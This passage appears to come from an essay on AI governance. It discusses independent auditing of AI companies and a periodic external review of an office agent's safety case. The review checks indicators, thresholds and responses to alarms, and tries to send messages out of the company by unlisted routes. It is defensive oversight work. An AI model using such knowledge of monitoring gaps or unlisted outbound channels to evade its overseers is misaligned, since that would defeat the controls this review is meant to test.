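Periodic review is less likely to become a formality if reviewers choose their own questions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria instead of only confirming results from tests the company selected. They also call for an official body to oversee auditors and for new ways of paying them that would make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

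For the office agent, the company could rely on the indicators to catch daily changes and have an outsider review the safety case every six months. The reviewer would compare it with the last version an outsider had examined, ask who approved each new threshold and why, and check what the company did after each alarm. The reviewer would also look for assumptions with no indicator, and try to send a message outside the company by a route that isn't on the list.
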